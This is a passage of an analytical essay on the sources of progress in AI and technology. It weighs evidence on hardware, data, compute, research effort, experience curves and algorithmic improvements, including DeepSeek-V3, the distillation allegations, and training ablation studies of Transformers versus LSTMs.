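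Hooker instead attributes success to what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas were better. In the 1980s and 1990s, several projects built special machines for AI, but most of the ones that worked favoured logic programming and suited neural networks badly. Chips designed for neural networks didn't last, because there was no large market to pay for them. GPUs survived because people bought them to play games. The main AI languages of the period, LISP and Prolog, also made neural networks awkward to write.

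If Hooker is right, Sutton's history can't show whether learning with large neural networks won because it is general or because video games happened to produce cheap chips that were good at multiplying matrices. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, a design intended to fix weaknesses in how convolutional networks handle rotation and spatial relationships. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. We don't know whether capsule networks would have done better on chips built for them, and Hooker accepts that such counterfactuals are hard to test. When she was writing, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to produce.

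The lottery is also less random than its name suggests. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware design by developing methods for chips that are not yet common, which helps create a market for those chips. Chipmakers responded to the success of neural networks by designing processors for them. Luck may explain less about the hardware of the following decade than about why the first suitable chip was a GPU.

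Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* attributes each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers had not previously used on a large scale. AlexNet used ImageNet. The Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use, made it practical to train on text from the whole web. Chatbots then learned from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models learned from automatic checkers, such as calculators and compilers. According to the essay, most of the underlying methods existed by the 1990s.

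The essay's most concrete evidence comes from a group that spent about a year adjusting a language model with a different design from the Transformer. After hundreds of changes, the model performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. The essay concludes that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any method can learn from it. One comparison between two carefully tuned designs is weak evidence for that conclusion, and training experiments show gains from the Transformer as well as from data.

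ImageNet is a better test. The best entry in its first contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28.2%. Before AlexNet, the best published result on that contest's images was 25.7%, and AlexNet reached 17.0%. The data had been available for at least two years, and other methods had made only modest progress with it. Compilers and calculators are a clearer example, because they existed for decades before anyone used them to train reasoning models. New data seems to have been necessary for some of these breakthroughs, but it became useful only when there was a method and enough compute to learn from it.

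### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the most discussed recent example of progress with restricted hardware. It published DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. American export controls prevented the company from buying the best chips, so it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the links between chips slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

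V3 combined several methods for saving computation, memory and communication. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and a later paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe the main ones:

- A mixture of experts divides part of the network into many smaller ones and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.
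- Multi-head latent attention compresses the information about earlier tokens that the model keeps in memory. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, needs 516.
- DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.
- A new schedule let the chips exchange data while they were calculating, which made the slower links less of a handicap.

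DeepSeek had already tested the first two in its previous model, and mixtures of experts were even older. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that 8-bit training worked in such a large model. Zhao and colleagues explain that the company made each design decision to fit the limits of its hardware. This looks like Hooker's hardware lottery, except that the researchers knew their hardware in advance and chose methods to suit it.

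DeepSeek-V3's final training took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. At $30,000 a chip, for example, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million. The $5.6 million is what it would cost to repeat the final run if one already knew exactly what to do. The figure for Bell Labs' spending on semiconductors similarly leaves out the wartime work on germanium.

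The published figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model of V3's design, close to the reported number, and concluded that DeepSeek had not departed from earlier scaling laws. This prediction checks the amount of compute but not the model's performance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. The elevenfold difference is impressive, but part of it comes from Meta's deliberate choice of a simpler design that uses more compute because every parameter is active.

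V3 also took a lot of compute, even though it was cheap compared with its competitors. It processed 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations each, for a total of roughly 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8 million times as much as AlexNet. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The ban may have encouraged efficient methods, but he evidently thought more and better chips would have helped. If V3's methods also save compute at larger scales, a company with ten times as many chips could use those methods to train a better model.

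### The dispute over distillation

DeepSeek's rivals say that it also distilled their models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models, and V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. According to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a US House committee in February 2026, and DeepSeek had not publicly responded by later that month.

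That February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged more specifically that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives DeepSeek's share as just over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1%. American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, but as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes, the disclosures don't measure how much the practice contributed. The argument has since moved to newer models, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of that month, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

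Just Security considers it clear that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency. The public evidence doesn't establish this for V3 and R1. Anthropic's figures don't show that DeepSeek used the exchanges to train either model, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the export controls that it said the episode justified. Still, a small number of exchanges could matter. At 2,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would amount to only 0.002% of the text V3 trained on. But the last stage of training, which shaped how V3 answers and reasons, took only 0.2% of the GPU hours, and a few good examples can have a large effect at that stage.

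If V3 learned much from American models, it depended on the spending of the companies that trained them, as the IBM PC depended on Intel's, although these companies were unwilling suppliers. A company trying to surpass the best existing models could not then expect to match DeepSeek's costs, because it would have no stronger model to learn from. Outsiders can't measure the effect, because they would have to retrain V3 without the disputed material, and DeepSeek has not released its training data.

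## Measured inputs: research effort, production and computing power

Case histories record the cost of a single invention or training run. To find out whether progress has become more expensive, economists need a field that has measured its progress the same way for decades and kept records of its spending. The microchip industry comes closest. The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years from 1971, a trend known as Moore's Law.

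### Researchers and chip density

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared this growth with the research that went into it. They define

research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers equals research and development (R&D) spending divided by the average earnings of men with at least a bachelor's degree, or the number of graduates the money could have hired. As the OECD points out, this differs from a headcount because companies also spend R&D money on equipment and materials. Dividing by wages stops the measure from rising just because salaries do. It also roughly adjusts for talent. If companies run out of good researchers and hire weaker ones at lower pay, the weaker ones count for less.

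For the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues collected the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 semiconductor equipment makers. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do a lot of unrelated research, so they used each conglomerate's patents to estimate how much of its spending to count. They found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Since the growth rate did not rise, they infer that research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to maintain its pace.

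"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

Bloom and colleagues treat the growth of chip density as constant, so the whole measured decline in productivity comes from the rise in spending. The calculation doesn't estimate what would have happened if effort had stayed at its 1971 level. They mention that research programmes often took the doubling of density as a target. If so, the industry may have been able to progress somewhat faster, and the ratio would understate what its researchers could have achieved. They also suggest that productivity fell so quickly because effort rose so quickly, with each discovery leaving fewer easy ones. Allowing for duplicated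 work makes the decline smaller. If Jones's exponent λ, which makes this adjustment, is 3/4, an 18-fold increase in researchers counts as about an 8.7-fold increase, and productivity fell by that smaller factor.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a growing stock of components by itself reduces the resources needed for progress. It fits better with the version of Weitzman's model in which developing useful ideas takes more resources over time.

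### Counting ideas and researchers

The factor of 18 depends heavily on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each company's R&D that its patents linked to semiconductors, they got an 8-fold rise. A broader count gave 26-fold. Counting only Intel gave 347-fold, mainly because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues had put the increase at 75-fold. All of these figures show an increase, but a forecaster who needs a number could choose from a very wide range.

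Some critics object more fundamentally that an idea has no natural unit. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate what happens if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage. Research productivity would then have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors was growing over a million times faster by the end of that period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly suggests it is unsurprising that doubling density from 32 million to 64 million times its 1970 level takes more researchers than the first doubling did.

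Bloom and colleagues accept that the unit is a matter of convenience, and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In their published reply, they add that if linear progress already requires exponentially more research, exponential progress must be harder still. The narrower question about exponential growth is the relevant one for anyone extrapolating a trend in doublings. The measure of returns to software research used in forecasts of automated AI research also counts doublings.

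Guzey and colleagues also show how adjustments could remove the decline. They halve the 8-fold figure because semiconductor companies now work on many products besides processors. They then suppose that the most talented engineers moved into software, which cuts output per researcher by a factor of four and cancels the remaining increase. Finally, they suppose that companies, now older and more bureaucratic, are half as effective as before. On these assumptions, ideas for denser chips became twice as easy to find. The last two factors are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it very unlikely that the effort needed stayed constant.

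Their doubt about talent is reasonable, though. Wages correct for talent only if pay follows ability closely, and in research it often doesn't. Steve Wozniak earned about $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was about 22% more than the average male graduate's $20,516, and few people would say the difference in pay reflected how much more productive he was.

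Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* raises a different objection, based on a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues. They counted patents per dollar of R&D at American companies and found no decline since 1977. The average ratio rose by 50%, although the data are too variable to be sure of an increase. The number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar tripled. The article concludes that researchers are as inventive as ever and that markets have become worse at rewarding the most productive companies.

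That may explain part of the slowdown in the wider economy, but it explains less about chips, because processor density is a technical achievement and leading manufacturers compete to adopt denser designs. Patents are also a poor unit of progress. If inventors now divide the same advance into more patents, patents per dollar can rise even while progress per dollar falls. The two ratios therefore measure different things, and neither gives the cost of an idea in the ordinary sense.

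### Experience curves

Chipmakers learn from making chips as well as from research. An experience curve describes the fall in a product's cost as its makers produce more of it:

cost = a·x^(−b).

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.3, every doubling cuts the cost by about 19% and every tenfold increase cuts it roughly in half. At that rate, if the first unit costs $1,000, the tenth costs about $500, the hundredth about $250 and the thousandth about $126. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern for aircraft in 1936.

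This looks like a recipe for making things cheaper by buying more of them, which is how some historians interpret the military purchases of early chips. But the curve would also appear if production had no effect on cost. Suppose that production grows exponentially at a rate g. After a while, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so that x = x₀e^(gt), where t is time and x₀ is the starting amount. Suppose also that cost falls at a rate m each year for reasons unrelated to production, such as discoveries in other industries. Then

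cost = a·x^(−b)·e^(−mt) = a·x₀^(−b)·e^(−(bg + m)t).

The data reveal only the sum bg + m, which a large b with a small m can produce as easily as the reverse. For example, suppose production doubles every two years and cost falls by 10% a year. Three explanations fit these figures perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if a government bought enough to make production double every year:

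| Explanation | Value of b | Yearly fall in cost so far | Yearly fall if production doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 0.3 | 10% | 19% |
| Experience and time equally | 0.15 | 10% | 14% |
| Time only | 0 | 10% | 10% |

An analyst needs data from a period when production grew unevenly, and preferably from one when it fell. More data from periods of steady growth cannot help. Reverse causality is also a problem, because a product that becomes cheaper for any reason will sell more. INET Oxford, an economics institute, notes that this limits the use of experience curves for judging policies that stimulate demand.

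### Why connected designs improve slowly

Experience curves are also steeper for some products than for others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) relates this difference to how a product's components depend on each other. In the paper's model, an engineer picks a component at random and changes it, which gives new random costs to that component and every component connected to it. The engineer keeps the change if these components cost less in total than before, and otherwise reverses it.

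Random changes are less likely to improve a design as its cost falls. Suppose the chance that a new version of one component costs less than c is proportional to c^γ, where γ describes how hard individual components are to improve. If a change affects d components, the chance that they all cost less than c is proportional to c^(dγ). Cost therefore falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent 1/(dγ), and halving the cost takes 2^(dγ) times as many attempts.

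With γ = 1, halving a product's cost takes twice as many attempts if its components are independent (d = 1), eight times as many if every change affects three components (d = 3), and 1,024 times as many if every change affects ten (d = 10). On the corresponding experience curves, each doubling of attempts lowers cost by 50%, 21% and 7%, respectively. When some components have more connections than others, a more general measure of design complexity, d*, replaces d.

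Two industries could therefore spend equally on research and progress at very different rates because the components of their products are connected differently. McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up long-run progress by reducing the connections between components. Probabilities multiplied in a similar way when Arthur and Polak's program had to get several parts of an adder right at once.

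The model produces an experience curve only by assuming that attempts increase in proportion to production. Its list of components is also fixed, so it can't represent the replacement of a vacuum tube with a transistor. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. The model therefore helps explain why refining a given design gets slower, but it is less useful for predicting how fast a whole technology will improve.

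### Production and research in the Second World War

American military production during the Second World War was closer to an experiment on how production affects costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) assembled an unusually large dataset on it in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* The armed forces ordered what the war required, mostly without regard to whether a product was getting cheaper, so reverse causality is less of a problem. Because output grew quickly and then fell, rather than rising steadily over time, the economists could estimate the effects of production and time on costs separately.

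They found that experience contributed roughly as much to the fall in costs as progress unrelated to a product's own output, which corresponds to the middle row of the table above. If the same held for a modern product, a government that sped up production would reduce the cost, but only by about half as much as a simple experience curve predicts.

"Unrelated to output" means unrelated to the output of that particular product. Many factories expanded at the same time, so if the makers of one aircraft learned from the makers of another, the gains would show up as an effect of time, as would gains from government research on better materials. A good deal of the half that the study attributes to time may therefore result from spending. The other half may not all be learning, since aircraft plants short of capacity met new orders partly by outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism. The war also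 lasted only a few years, and factories that suddenly had to make munitions in huge numbers may have had more obvious inefficiencies to remove than makers of a mature product would.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the effects of American research funding in the Second World War. The government's new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid for one of the largest programmes of applied research in the country's history. Gross and Sampat collected data on all the inventions it funded and examined what happened afterwards in the places and technologies that received the money. The contracts started clusters of invention around the country, with more high-technology businesses and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the contracts had ended. According to the American Economic Association, Route 128, the ring of technology companies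 outside Boston, would probably not have developed in the same way without the wartime money.

Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence to self-reinforcing growth and the advantages of being near other inventors. If they are right, a temporary increase in resources left behind people, companies and techniques that later inventors could use. The history of the transistor follows the same sequence, with wartime radar contracts paying for the germanium, but in one laboratory instead of across many places.

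The war made the size of the programme independent of commercial prospects, but the OSRD did not award contracts at random. It needed results quickly and had good reason to choose the strongest laboratories in the most promising fields, some of which would have grown anyway. Comparing places also cannot show how much the whole country gained, because a cluster may grow by attracting engineers who would have invented things elsewhere. Gross and Sampat found that wartime research permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies the OSRD had funded. Some of the growth in those fields may therefore have replaced growth in others.

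### Computing power in five fields

Research budgets and production figures are indirect measures of what engineers used. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, instead collected data on computing power in five fields. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Variation "explained" | Data points |
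|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in temperature, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The Elo rating measures a player's strength from results against other players. A player rated 242 points higher than an opponent should win about 80% of the points in a match. In all five fields, constant gains required exponentially growing computing power. Chess programs used 38% more each year and Go programs 95% more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement, and warn that progress will slow if computers stop getting cheaper.

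Those percentages are values of R², which measures how closely the data points follow the fitted line, not the share of progress that an input caused. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year, 50 from better methods and 50 from computers that double in speed every year. Its rating rises in a perfectly straight line with each doubling of speed, so R² is 100%, although faster computers caused only half of the gain. As with experience curves, the problem arises because methods and computers both improve with time.

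Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that computing power improves results. The American weather service, for instance, can give a forecast two hours of computing time instead of the usual one and check whether it becomes more accurate. Owners have also paid for increasingly expensive machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if the machines didn't help. These are good reasons to believe that computing power matters, but they don't show how much of the historical improvement it caused. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by crediting computing power together with the algorithms needed to use it.

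The Deep Blue team's hardware planning provides a partial check on the regression for chess. The team expected to gain about 200 points from making the machine ten times faster, not far below the regression's 242, which suggests that most of the slope reflects computing power. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a calculation that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Methods therefore clearly contributed far more than the 12% that the regression leaves unexplained. Thompson and colleagues also measure computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examines per second, which better programming can raise on the same chip.

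The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, but forecasters also gained satellites and other new sources of observations over those years, and the regression's estimate of the effect of computing power includes the effect of these observations. In protein folding, only five of about 200 papers contained enough information to estimate the computing power used. Two of the five describe AlphaFold and its successor, which differed from earlier programs in design as well as in size.

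The result for oil comes from one company. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four, but two had too few data points and they did not trust the figures for a third. They also removed the long-term trend first, so the 85% refers only to the remaining variation. In their regression, each tenfold increase in computing power raises BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have raised the rate by 228 points. The same regression has the increasing difficulty of drilling lower the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. A success rate cannot change by more than 100 points, so the regression can at best describe small changes.

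Go shows how a new method can make spending worthwhile. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many partly random games from it. Two years later the developers of MoGo ran their program on supercomputers, and the cost of the hardware used for Go jumped. That cost reached a new peak in 2016, when AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In chess, hardware cost peaked with Deep Blue in 1996–97 and then fell, while programs kept getting stronger. These histories fit a pattern in which spending rises after a method shows promise, which a regression on computing power alone would not capture.

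### Uneven progress in algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used textbooks and research papers to trace how many steps the best known algorithm for a problem needed at different dates. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a draft on the same subject, the family for sorting a list has 25 algorithms.

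Two sorting algorithms show how an algorithm's value can depend on scale. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring items and takes roughly n² steps for a list of n items, while merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones and takes roughly n·log₂n. Merge sort needs about a hundredth as many steps as bubble sort for a thousand items, and about one fifty-thousandth as many for a million. Its advantage grows with the length of the list, as the advantage of scale-dependent innovations in AI grows with compute.

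About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% had improvements that Sherry and Thompson call transformative. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families improved at least as much as hardware did. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, which covers 113 families, includes examples from both ends of the range. For a million items, algorithms that find the stretch of a list with the largest sum improved much faster than chips, while algorithms that build a certain kind of balanced tree did not. Because rates vary so much, a few examples such as chess and Go cannot establish a typical one. Thompson told MIT News, in *How quickly do algorithms improve*, that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware when problems reach billions or trillions of data points.

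The study covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, so it leaves out neural networks. It also gives every family of algorithms the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. A family can stop improving because little improvement is left to make. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can sort a list in many fewer steps than merge sort. Other families may have stalled because few people worked on them, and the study has no measure of effort that could separate these cases.

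Computing power may also affect how quickly people find better methods. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore until computers are fast enough. This seems unlikely for sorting, where a mathematician can count the steps on paper. It is more plausible for chess programs and neural networks, because their designers can rarely tell whether a change helps without running it many times.

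## Training experiments that separate methods, data and compute

Anyone with enough computers can retrain a neural network with one part changed, whereas nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry with fewer researchers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on language models to investigate which methods produced a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That figure is a statistical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues (2024).

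### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time, usually for an older one. They compared the networks at a fixed loss, the average error in predicting the next token.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each layer | Rescaling the numbers that leave it | 1.87 |
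| AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter | Ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a formula for a neuron's output | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for shrinking the training steps | Inverse-square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

Single ablations tend to overstate a component's contribution. Multiplying all the single gains, including the one from switching to Transformers, gives 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern network with its predecessor, the gain was only 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the product was 3.55, and the measured gain from all four together was 1.33. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

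Some methods are hard to test in such small networks. Including published estimates for three of these (mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens) brings the total to about 76-fold. The gain to be explained is still about 290 times larger.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

The Transformer's predecessor was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on those that help predict the next one. During training it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits GPUs. Translation programs already used attention alongside LSTMs before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. The Transformer kept attention and removed the LSTM.

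Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers, and fitted the scaling law L = E + A/C^α to each design. They fixed E, the part of the loss that compute cannot remove, at 1.9, and estimated α as 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the removable part of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 1,700 times as much for the Transformer and 31,000 times as much for the LSTM.

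The ratio of the two exponents is 1.39. If a Transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^1.39, or about 24, times more to keep up with it, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. Suppose the advantage starts at tenfold:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 240 | 24 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 150 |
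| 1,000,000 | 2.1 billion | 2,100 |

The last column can rise without any improvement to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured part of this rise directly. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. But the effect of choosing AdamW over ordinary gradient descent stayed about the same at every scale they tried, as did the effects of the four later changes to the Transformer.

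### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Their rule for ten times more compute was to make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built the Chinchilla model, found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to the small size of Kaplan's test models, a parameter count that left some out, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model size.

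According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, correcting the mistake increases compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. They assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, although for many models only the developer knows whether that is true.

The correction changed how developers divided their existing resources, without adding any component or compute. Schumpeter would probably have accepted this as a new combination. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that the correction came late because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding the mistake took many large runs. If he is right, developers needed scale both to discover the correction and to benefit from it.

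### The reconstructed gain

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

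The first two are scale-dependent innovations, and together they account for 88% of the doublings. For a university group that never trained a model with more than 10^16 FLOP, a decade of new methods might have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips under Moore's Law over the same period.

The true share of scale-dependent methods may be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixtures of experts a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers in which that gain grows with compute. The papers differ on its size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Counting mixtures of experts as scale-dependent would raise the share from 88% to about 97%.

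Most of the gain came from the Transformer and larger budgets together, so these figures can't show how much is due to invention and how much to spending. Budgets at the 2023 level would have produced much less progress without the Transformer, which would itself have been a useful but modest improvement if spending had stayed lower.

Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to say how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues calculated two rates of progress for a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get larger every year but don't otherwise change. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Their efficiency relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. The 63% doesn't measure how fast researchers discover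 better methods, since in this example they discover none after the first year.

### Testing the extrapolation and the old baseline

The 3,360-fold total rests on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The range that Gundlach and colleagues used for the fit starts at 10^16 FLOP, so it spans a factor of only about 20. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger than the largest run.

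They tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. If both curves must still pass through the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that condition, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but the curves no longer fit the experiments, so the first range is the fairer test. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case. The statistical errors on the exponents are far smaller than 25%, but they only describe how well a straight line fits the runs, not whether the line stays straight for another five orders of magnitude.

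The "scale-invariant" changes also look less constant over such a wide range. The older Transformer had an exponent of 0.089 and the modern one had 0.093. If that difference is real, it would add a factor of about 1.7 over five orders of magnitude.

So it means little that the total is within a factor of 6.5 of the older estimate. In an online discussion of an essay by Beren Millidge, a reader quoted a total of 6,930-fold from an earlier version of the paper, and a co-author replied that the main findings would matter even if the total were off by a factor of ten. That seems right, because the Transformer's value would still depend on compute if the exponent gap were smaller, as long as it persisted.

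The comparison depends on how well the LSTM was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate at eleven model sizes, using the same search as for the Transformer. They left out dropout because the LSTM did better without it. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. But engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might find a better exponent for the LSTM.

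Two other features of the set-up may have held the LSTM back. Its parameter updates went back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. And as the networks grew, the Transformer became wider and deeper, but the LSTM only became wider. A single layer worked best for the LSTM at 20 million parameters, but presumably no one would build an LSTM a thousand times larger with only one layer.

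*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) adds to this doubt. The xLSTM is a modernised LSTM, and at the best model size for each compute budget it matched or beat Transformers. Its recurrent step takes less compute than attention, so the same budget can train a larger model. Recurrence itself is therefore probably not why the old LSTM scaled badly. The xLSTM can't replace the historical baseline, though, because it includes ideas that nobody had in 2017. The experiments also compare two complete designs, so they don't identify which part of the Transformer produced the better exponent.

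### Better data

All these comparisons held the text constant, because a network's losses on different collections of text can't be compared. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total. They found in the literature that most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency.

Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data is the main cause of recent improvement in AI models. Forecasters usually subtract the effect of compute and call the remainder "algorithmic", though it includes the effect of better data. His example is Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits its training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a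 child whose parents have drilled it for an exam. The example does not isolate data quality, since training on more data also takes more compute. Millidge suggests that training old and new methods on old and new data with the same compute would be a cleaner test.

Researchers published an experiment very like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models in a seven-by-seven grid of recipes and collections and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

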